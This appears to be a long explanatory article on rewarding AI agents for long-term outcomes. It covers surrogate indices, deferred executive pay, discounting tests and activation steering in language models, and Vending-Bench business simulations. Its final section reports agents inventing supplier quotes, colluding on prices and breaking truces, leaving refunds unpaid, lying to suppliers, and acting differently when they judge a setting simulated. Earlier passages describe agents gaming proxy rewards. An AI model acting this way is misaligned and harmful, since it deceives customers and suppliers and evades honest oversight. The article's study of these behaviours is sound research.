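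Both groups received an AI's opinion, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from the other AI's pushback. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and the intention to return, which the researchers measured right after the conversation. These measures don't show whether anybody later apologised or came to rely on the chatbot.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which a representative British sample of 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up took place after two weeks, and the share was 60 percent for serious problems and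 high-stakes recommendations. Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

Some participants would presumably have done the same without the advice, and all of them were reporting on themselves. People also seem to weigh the reasons they get. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. The trial shows that many people act on approval-trained advice and that their willingness to follow it is a poor measure of its benefit, but it doesn't show that such advice harms people in general.

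### Who decides what is good for the user?

Denton and colleagues argue that developers should train for long-term well-being as well as immediate satisfaction, because the two can conflict. For example, AI help can get a student through an exercise but leave them with a false sense of competence. A companion chatbot can ease loneliness in the moment but make human friendships seem like hard work, because friends get angry and have needs of their own. But the evidence is mixed. Practising a difficult conversation with an AI can build confidence for the real one, and companion chatbots can improve the long-term well-being of people who already have a moderate social network.

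Denton and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal, including the difficulty of tracing late effects to a model's behaviour. Random assignment can separate these effects from those of other events in users' lives, but diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to scale up, and their results usually arrive after the developers have finished the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a year-long study of its users would have averaged over several versions. Detecting small effects also requires large samples. A trial needs almost 1,600 people in each group to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

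Even perfect measurements would not remove the objection from paternalism. If users prefer comfort and a developer rewards an agent for criticising them because it will do them more good, the developer is overruling them. Standards of well-being also differ between people and cultures, and what is good for one user can harm others. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values, rather than replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. Others could then criticise the choice, but developers would still have to decide how an agent should respond to a grieving user who wants immediate reassurance.

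After the rollback, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Even with that control, a user might ask for blunt feedback on Monday and switch it off during an argument on Thursday, and the developer would still have to decide which request to honour.

Hindsight ratings are less paternalistic than an expert's list of what is good for people, since users judge the results by their own standards. They work well when a buyer discovers that a recommended television lacks 8K, but they are less reliable when the advice changes the user's standards. A man whose chatbot convinced him that he was right to fall out with his brother may still be grateful a year later, and his rating would not include any harm the quarrel did to his brother.

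## How can a reward reflect results that arrive months later?

A simulated outcome can reach a rater within minutes, but a real one may take months, and the agent does many other things in the meantime. Suppose the shop's agent acts 1,000 times a day and the shop adds up its profit after 90 days. The shop then has one profit figure for 90,000 actions. Working out which of those actions deserve credit for it is called the *credit assignment* problem.

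Repeating the quarter and looking at the totals hardly helps with single actions. If each action independently moves profit up or down by about 1 dollar, the quarterly total typically varies by $\sqrt{90{,}000} = 300$ dollars. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an action that adds 1 dollar, the shop would have to compare about 1.4 million quarters with the action and as many without it. Rules are much easier to judge. A rule that changes 900 of the actions and adds 1 dollar each time moves the total by 900 dollars, three times the usual variation, so a handful of quarters would show it. (Real profits also depend on the weather and the economy, so both figures are optimistic.)

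Even a few quarters is a long time to wait for a result when a developer wants to update the agent next week. The developer can either predict the result from early signals and base the reward on that prediction, or wait for the result itself.

### Predicting the late result

Medical researchers often use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, such as tumour size for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates. The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that records who received a treatment and what the surrogates were, but whose late outcome isn't known yet. The second comes from older records, which contain the surrogates and the late outcome but not the treatment.

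From the older records, the researcher estimates the average late outcome $Y$ for people with early signals $S$ and background characteristics $X$. This estimate is the *surrogate index*:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned treatment at random, the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect. A developer could use the same index as a reward, so a shop agent gets credit after a week for the profit the week's signals predict.

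The estimate is correct under three conditions. Assignment must be random, or as good as random among people with the same background $X$. The same signals must predict the same outcome in the older records as in the new group. The most demanding condition is *surrogacy*: the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signals, and no hidden factor influences both the signals and the outcome. Once we know somebody's signals and background, knowing whether they received the treatment should not improve our prediction of the outcome. The researcher can't test this with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

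Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s, helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial with 5,445 people in Riverside found that it raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's late results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. With a year and a half of employment, earnings and welfare data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average employment effect over the same year and a half was 11.7 points, almost twice the nine-year figure, because the effect later faded.

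With only the first three months of signals, the index gave 1.1 points. Direct tests also showed that surrogacy failed when the signals covered nine months or less. Anyone using such an index therefore has to find out how many early signals are enough, which in this case required the full nine years of data. The index was also partly predicting something it already contained, because the first year and a half is a sixth of the nine-year outcome. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, to which GAIN would contribute one entry.

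### A coupon that breaks the prediction

Suppose the shop's records show that customers who order again within a week of a complaint bring in 60 dollars of profit over the rest of the quarter, while the others bring in 10. The shop rewards its agent according to the profit these figures predict. The agent starts sending everyone who complains a coupon that expires in seven days, along with daily reminders.

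| | No coupon | Coupon and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who order within a week | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted later profit per customer | $25 | $45 |
| Actual later profit per customer | $25 | $20 |

The index credits the agent with 20 dollars per customer, although the agent has lost the shop 5 dollars per customer, before counting the cost of the coupons. Early orders used to be a sign of loyalty, which brought in the later profit. The coupon produces orders from customers who are no more loyal than before and still bring in 10 dollars each. The reminders also annoy everyone, which costs the shop 5 dollars of later profit per customer, and no early signal records the annoyance.

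More signals can reduce such errors. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce the bias. In the shop, the number of people who unsubscribe from its e-mails might measure some of the annoyance.

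An index is less reliable for training an agent than for a one-off experiment, because the agent tries many actions and repeats those with high predictions, including those whose predictions are too high. People can cause the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant described how a team might learn that users' activity after seven days predicts their activity after 60, and then send them a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity at seven days, but it no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it did before.

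Hidden causes are a problem even when nobody games the index. People with more free time use a platform more both this week and next year, so this week's use predicts next year's even if one doesn't cause the other. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method to handle them. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that their platforms could rule out hidden causes, and preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments. That approach requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few platforms have that many.

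A lasting change to an algorithm also violates surrogacy, because it keeps affecting users after the early signals are measured. For example, if an agent sends reminders all quarter, the effects of the third month's reminders can't come through signals measured in the first week.

### What long experiments found

Companies have sometimes run experiments long enough to compare early and late effects. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements on its search page. Clicks also depend on the season and on other changes to the system, which can hide a small change in habits. Google therefore showed two groups different advertisements for months and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier.

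Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicted these changes for new designs, but they had few data points because each came from a study of about three months. Google used the results to change how it ranks advertisements. It also cut advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and the business. They all worked in Google's advertising group, but their finding conflicted with the short-term tests, which could have supported showing more advertisements.

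*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test, which the music service Pandora ran for 21 months on almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned them to groups that heard, on average, between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements per hour. By the last month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening by 2.1 percent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle, and a test of one or two months could have understated it by a factor of three.

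That error might not have changed the decision. The control group heard about 3.6 advertisements per hour, so adding one is a 28 percent increase. Even with 2.1 percent less listening, Pandora would play about 25 percent more advertisements. Whether this is profitable depends on advertisement prices and on subscriptions. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took more than a year to stabilise but subscriptions took less than six months. The right waiting time therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the action.

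Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that early and late effects usually have the same sign. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments. But two months is short compared with Pandora's year, and a platform's early and late decisions could often agree simply because most changes have little effect. Teams also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so those effects are missing from the long-term record.

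Size is less reliable than sign. On social media, participants reported, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, the share visible after $t$ days is

$$1 - 2^{-t/30}.$$

A one-week test would show about 15 percent of the final effect, and a two-week test about 28 percent. A platform could estimate the final effect by dividing the measured effect by that share, if the new change follows the same curve as the old ones.

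Early effects do sometimes reverse, particularly when a platform changes how it treats low-quality content. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 percent lower than in the comparison group after three weeks, but higher after three months. An agent trained on the early figures would have made the wrong choice in both cases. These are also the cases where an agent that selects content has the most to gain from low quality.

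Rewards based on predicted long-term results have also worked in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for offering discounts to newspaper subscribers. Rules chosen to maximise revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice. Rules chosen with a surrogate index performed similarly to rules chosen with actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a platform can run only a few.

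### Staying is not the same as benefiting

These experiments measure whether people keep using or paying for a product, which is more informative than whether they click. When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine Bing less relevant, users had to refine their searches more often, so the number of searches would have suggested rising interest. Return visits revealed the problem, because users gradually lost confidence and could go elsewhere, so they came back less often.

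If they can't, or if the product is habit-forming, people may keep using it without benefiting. Long-term revenue can even rise because a service gets worse. At Pandora, more advertisements led more listeners to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. Some platforms have asked users about their well-being, but Denton and colleagues consider measuring and optimising for it an open problem.

### Paying managers later

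Companies face the same problem with their managers. Suppose a manager can skip 100,000 dollars of maintenance this year, which would cause 300,000 dollars of repairs next year. If her bonus is 1 percent of this year's profit, she gains 1,000 dollars by skipping it, but if the bonus is 1 percent of both years' profit, she loses 2,000 dollars. Companies lengthen the period by *deferring* bonuses, by granting shares that *vest*, or become fully the manager's, only after some years, and by *clawback*, which takes back pay after a bad result comes to light.

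Delaying a reward doesn't help if nobody measures the later results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Strong rewards for the easily measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed wage. If the shop can count closed complaints but not goodwill, paying a bonus for each closed complaint can be worse than paying no bonus.

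Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explains why managers might sacrifice future earnings to raise current ones even when investors know they do this. Suppose a manager can add 1 dollar to this year's reported earnings at a cost of 1.20 next year. Investors expect every manager to do this, so they subtract a dollar from the earnings each one reports. If a manager refrains, her company appears to have earned a dollar less than it did. Every manager therefore inflates earnings, nobody is fooled, and each company loses 20 cents. The argument would also apply to an agent whose graders assume that every progress report is exaggerated.

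John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that sacrificed a little value. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate such behaviour.

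Vesting dates help show how managers respond to deferred pay, because companies usually set the dates years ahead and current business conditions are unlikely to explain them. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) found that growth in research and capital spending slowed in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares vested. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018), Edmans and other co-authors found that companies released about 20 percent more discretionary news in months when they expected the chief executive to sell vested shares, and the additional news was positive. Slower investment growth isn't always a mistake, but the timing suggests that deferring pay creates a new date on which appearances matter, much like the end of an episode.

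Clawback can also shift short-termism from one form to another. Chan, Chen and colleagues reported in 2015 that American companies which adopted it voluntarily manipulated their accounts less but did more to raise current earnings by changing their operations, for example by cutting research. Their clawbacks applied to misstated accounts, and a company can cut research without misstating anything.

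None of this shows that companies in general are short-sighted. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Steven Kaplan (2018) notes that critics have called American companies short-sighted for decades. If they had been right, underinvestment should have reduced profits by now, but corporate profits were near record levels when he wrote. Investors also fund young companies that lose money for years. High profits can have other causes, such as weak competition, and an average can hide many bad decisions. Still, Kaplan's evidence makes it hard to argue that the distortions around vesting dates have caused a general decline.

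### What carries over to an AI agent

If developers don't update a language model after deployment, a reward that arrives 90 days after the model's work can only influence a version they train later. Deferred pay influences a manager before she receives it because she expects the money and wants to spend it, whereas a language model doesn't spend wages. A model may act differently when its instructions mention a later review, but that response comes from its earlier training.

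| Tool | How it works on a manager | How it could work on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred bonus | She expects the payment and acts accordingly | Developers train a later version on the late result |
| Clawback | She may lose money she already has | Developers correct a reward before using it, or retrain |
| Deposit or liability | She or her employer pays for harm | The operator pays, and can retrain, restrict or replace the agent |

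Deferring rewards is easier with software in one respect. Managers have bills to pay and often want extra compensation for waiting, but developers can delay a model's reward without paying extra. Giving a reward early and clawing it back later therefore has no advantage over waiting. A reward of 1 today and a correction of −1 in 90 days add up to 0, the same as if the developers had waited and given 0. But if they train on the first reward before the correction arrives, the model has already changed, and correcting the recorded reward doesn't undo that. The developers have to train the model further or go back to an earlier version.

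The main problem with waiting is that the result may describe a model that is no longer in use. Developers can reweight old records by how much more or less likely the new model is to take the recorded actions, but over a long series of actions these weights become extreme. If the new model is 1 percent more likely to take each of 1,000 actions, the combined weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A few old records can then dominate the training. Denton and colleagues argue that the field needs new infrastructure to turn evidence from long studies into training objectives.

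A fixed wage also has no exact counterpart in model training. In Holmström and Milgrom's argument, a worker on a fixed wage may still do a reasonable job of everything, whereas a model that receives no further reward keeps the behaviour it has. That may be better than training it hard on a bad proxy, but only if the existing behaviour is good.

Deposits and liability work on the operator, the company that runs the agent and does care about money. Suppose the operator gains 5 dollars by letting the agent brush off a complaint, and there is a 40 percent chance that the harm comes to light within 90 days. If the operator forfeits a deposit of $D$ dollars in that case, brushing off the complaint stops paying when

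$$0.4\,D > 5, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad D > 12.50.$$

With 100 complaints a day, the operator would have about 112,500 dollars tied up at any time. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, this costs about 15 cents per complaint. But the deposit doesn't deter harm that surfaces on day 91, and it can't cover a much larger loss.

Some recent projects use parts of this approach. ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, provides registers for agents' identities, client feedback and checks of their work. People who put up a deposit can carry out these checks, but each checking service sets its own rules for who forfeits what. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard and audits.

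An operator that pays for late harm still has to work out which of the agent's 90,000 actions caused it, but it has a financial reason to run long tests and look for better early signals. Insurance passes part of that task to the insurer, which has to predict late results from early signals, such as audit scores, to set a premium before any harm occurs. For a new model, the insurer has few past losses to check that prediction against.

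## Do language models prefer sooner or later rewards?

A deployed language model has no gamma to look up, so researchers estimate its patience with a test that psychologists and economists use on people. The model chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as $1,000 today or $1,200 in a year. The tester then varies the later sum to find the *indifference point*, where the model is equally likely to pick either option.

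Suppose a model is indifferent between 1,000 dollars today and 1,500 in a year. Its weight on a dollar received in a year is then 1,000/1,500, or about 0.67. The tester repeats this for other delays and fits a discount curve to the weights, because one delay is not enough to determine the curve's shape. An exponential curve fitted to the one-year weight alone predicts that the model would be indifferent between 1,000 dollars today and about 7,600 in five years, while a hyperbolic curve predicts 3,500.

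### A smooth curve for GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars immediately and an amount from 500 to 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the discount weights they inferred for GPT-4o, and an exponential curve fitted poorly. Across the models they analysed, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size while the exponential fit got worse.

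The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so it shows how the consistent models discounted but not how common consistency is. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of models have followed it, so the curve is weak evidence about current ones.

The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that larger models give considerable weight to the future, although Mazeika and colleagues infer this from it. A hyperbolic agent with a steep $k$ of 1 per month gives a reward in five years a weight of 1/61, while an exponential agent with a monthly gamma of 0.99 gives it a weight of 0.55. The experiment also couldn't detect preference reversals like the one over the supplier's rebate, because one option was always immediate.

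### Answers that follow no curve

Other tests have produced much less orderly answers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used sums between 6 and 85 dollars and delays of up to six months. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depends on the extra delay $d$ and the premium $r$, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one:

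$$P(\text{later}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\, d + b_r\, r)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an ordinary impatient chooser, $b_d$ is negative and $b_r$ is positive, so a longer wait requires a larger premium. For example, someone offered 20 dollars might want 22 to wait two weeks and 25 to wait six.

Most of the models didn't follow this pattern, despite being prompted to weigh the payoff against the wait. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the fitted premium shrank as the wait grew. The larger Qwen3-8B followed the pattern most clearly, but its indifference points depended on whether it reasoned in writing before answering. All the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems.

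The wording of a prompt can affect a model's choice as much as the sums on offer. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from six companies. Each model considered eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first choice where it would take the later payment. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They also ran the test with an added sentence that told the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented.

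Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, came close to the largest possible shift between the two instructions, which was 0.33. Some, including GPT-4o, discounted later payments more when the prompt asked for a future orientation. The two responsive models also leaned towards later payments when told to act as a finance minister, and towards earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. This responsiveness is useful if a shop wants an agent to adopt its priorities, but it makes it harder to tell which answer reflects the model's own preference.

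GPT-4o had a smooth discount curve in one test, but in the other its answers to the same question were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compared models like it to random number generators. The format may explain much of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one comparison at a time, and their general method swaps the order of the options and combines repeated answers. Averages can form a smooth curve even when single answers are noisy, but a customer who asks for advice gets a single answer. The eight-choice list also requires a model to make all the comparisons before it gives a number, which may be hard for a model that doesn't reason first.

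Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a 27-question test designed for people. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of a human comparison group, whose rate $k$ was about 0.013 per day. The models were therefore more patient than the people, but they still discounted future money heavily. Even at an eighth of the human rate, 100 dollars in a year is worth about 63 dollars today, while a shop that borrows at 5 percent should value it at about 95. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

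The same researchers tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. When told that only results within the next few years mattered, the study's main model, a version of Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late to count. The model's choice depended mostly on the position of the options in the prompt, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference.

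Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the deadline test to 29 other models. Only strong commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A wrong answer shows that a model failed to apply the deadline, not that it was impatient. The newer commercial models' results suggest that this failure isn't inherent in language models.

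### Changing the preference from inside

Even if a model's answers vary with the wording of a question, its internal representation of time might be more stable. Each layer of a language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called *activations*. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for activations in Qwen3-4B that distinguish short-term from long-term answers. A simple classifier told the two apart with 99.2 percent accuracy using activations from layer 26 of 36.

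A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also copied activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another and measured how the model's choice changed. These experiments and several other methods pointed to roughly the second half of the network, especially the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. The same layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so the region isn't dedicated to patience.

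*Steering* tests the causal link more directly. The researcher averages the activations for long-term answers, subtracts the average for short-term answers, and rescales the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction $\hat d$. While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$ in one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \hat d$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards long-term answers and a negative one towards short-term answers. In Qwen3-4B, steering in layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering worked best a few layers before the layer where the classifier was most accurate. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

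Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied the method to a model with 32 billion parameters. They computed the direction from answers to questions about plans and priorities. In one pair, a project team could consider what it can deliver in 30 days or where it wants to be in ten years. They then asked the model a different kind of question, in which a user has an offer of one sum now or another after a delay and wants to know which to take. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years. With the strongest steering in layer 40, the results were:

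| Steering | Later sum needed to match 100 dollars now | Answers that chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | $834 | 36% |
| None | $267 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | $112 | 80% |

The sums in the table are averages over all delays, and the effect was largest for long waits. At ten years, it took more than 56 times as much money to get the model to wait under short-term steering as under long-term steering. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects, which didn't consistently match the sign of $\alpha$. This is good evidence that the direction affects choices about money, although it was computed without any questions about money.

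It is less clear what the direction represents. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, and short-term ones more urgent. Steering may change this whole style of answer, and the model may become more patient about money as a result. The strongest intervention was also large, in some layers more than half the size of the activations it changed. The researchers didn't test whether asking the model to think long-term would have worked as well.

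The evidence comes from one family of models with written reasoning turned off, and the two studies aren't fully independent because Justin Shenk worked on both. The unsteered baseline also changes with how the model picks its words. The later sum it needed in order to choose waiting rose from 267 to 322 dollars when it sampled words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. A designer could use steering to make such a model more or less patient, but not to set a particular discount factor.

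### From answers to conduct

A model that chooses 1,500 dollars in a year neither waits the year nor receives the money. Tak and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which a model chose between 20 and 30 dollars, with no delay for either. The model wrote that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the 30 dollars.

When no real payment is involved, the model may be imitating how people answer such questions, working out the better investment, or playing the role in the prompt. Choices about money are an awkward measure of patience even for people. Somebody who can borrow at 5 percent should choose $1,100 in a year over $1,000 today, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $1,000 now and have $50 left after repaying the loan. Mráz and Shenk avoid part of the problem because the money in their question belongs to the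 user, which makes their results most relevant to models that give advice. An agent could still recommend patience to a customer while cutting corners in its own work.

One remedy is to give choices a consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. The experiments didn't involve delay, but a tester could adapt the design by letting a model do some tedious work now to avoid more later.

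A model's choices between set options don't fully predict what it writes when it can answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with preferences inferred from forced choices. The largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60 percent of the time. A long task differs even more from a forced choice, because the agent has to notice that a trade-off exists, remember its plan and act on it many times.

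None of these studies tests whether a model's choices between sums of money predict its behaviour in a long task, and no other published study seems to. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many turns to future work. The nearest attempt is an experiment in which Mráz and Shenk steered their model while it planned trips for 180 travel requests, then measured how many commonsense checks the plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term improved the score, while steering towards the short term or very strongly towards the long term lowered it. The model never had to give up anything now for a later gain, so the score measures planning skill more than patience. Mráz and Shenk also don't know which checks had different results.

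Comparing many models wouldn't easily settle the question, because stronger models tend to answer more consistently and also do better at long tasks, so a link between the two could reflect general ability. Steering one model toward sooner rewards and toward later ones, then having each version run the same simulated shop, would be more informative. A third version, steered by the same amount in a random direction, would serve as a control. The tester could then see whether the version that accepts 112 dollars later instead of 100 now also pays more refunds to keep customers, and whether it still does so after hundreds of other decisions.

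## How do language-model agents behave in long-running work?

Simulated businesses show how language models behave over thousands of steps when nobody asks them about patience, though they don't measure a discount rate. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and Andon Labs scores it by its final bank balance. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by e-mail, moves them from storage to the machine and sets prices. It starts with 500 dollars and pays a fee of 2 dollars a day, which would use up the money in 250 days if it sold nothing. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than 10 days in a row.

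During the simulated year, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal. Deliveries arrive late, a supplier the agent trusts can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the public leaderboard. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. The seven best results were then:

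| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Each figure is an average of only five or six runs, and the leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, so its lead over Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that it performs better. Newer models don't always earn more, as Opus 5.5 shows. But the record has risen by about $822 a month, and the leading models keep working at a steady rate all year.

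In early 2025, language-model agents could not reliably run a simulated vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reported average final sums of 2,218 dollars for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 335 for GPT-4o, while one person who worked at the task for five hours made 844. These sums included unsold stock and runs stopped after 2,000 messages, so they aren't comparable with results from the current version of the benchmark. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the simulator went on charging 2 dollars a day, the model tried to report this to the FBI. Failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

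Memory limits may explain a later failure better than undervaluing future earnings does. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, kept overlapping notes under names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN", and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It earned more when Andon Labs set it to reason less. Andon Labs hypothesizes that long reasoning fills the model's limited working memory, so the model has to condense its history more often and loses details.

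### Refunds, invented bids and broken truces

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 round, knowing that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed.

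TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers when it negotiated with suppliers. It proposed or joined agreements with its rivals to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. The agents could report one another to management, but every report got the same automated reply, and nobody intervened.

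GPT-5.6 Sol gave customers back $655 across the six competitive runs and still finished first, whereas Opus 5 gave back only $8.54. During one run, Opus 5 concluded that it could save money and tokens by leaving refund e-mails unanswered, and it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

Other models behaved differently, and conduct didn't simply improve or worsen with each release:

- Claude Opus 4.6, in its review at the end of the year, listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies, according to Claude World. It also got a 40 percent discount by telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, which was false.
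- Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs found no other deception or attempts to gain power over rivals.
- Claude Fable 5 returned to lying to suppliers. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten.
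- Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, the three newest models, didn't collude at all, but each of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

These results don't show that misconduct is profitable. Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its competitive rounds, and it finished last of three. GPT-5.5 won without ever accepting an offer to collude, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* attributes the win to lower prices. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than Opus 4.7, but it also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, a loss unrelated to honesty.

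The models often realise that they are in a simulation, so they could behave better or worse when running a real shop. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it worried that the designers might have programmed a penalty. Both reactions depend on what the model thinks will happen to it or to others, which could change with real customers and real penalties.

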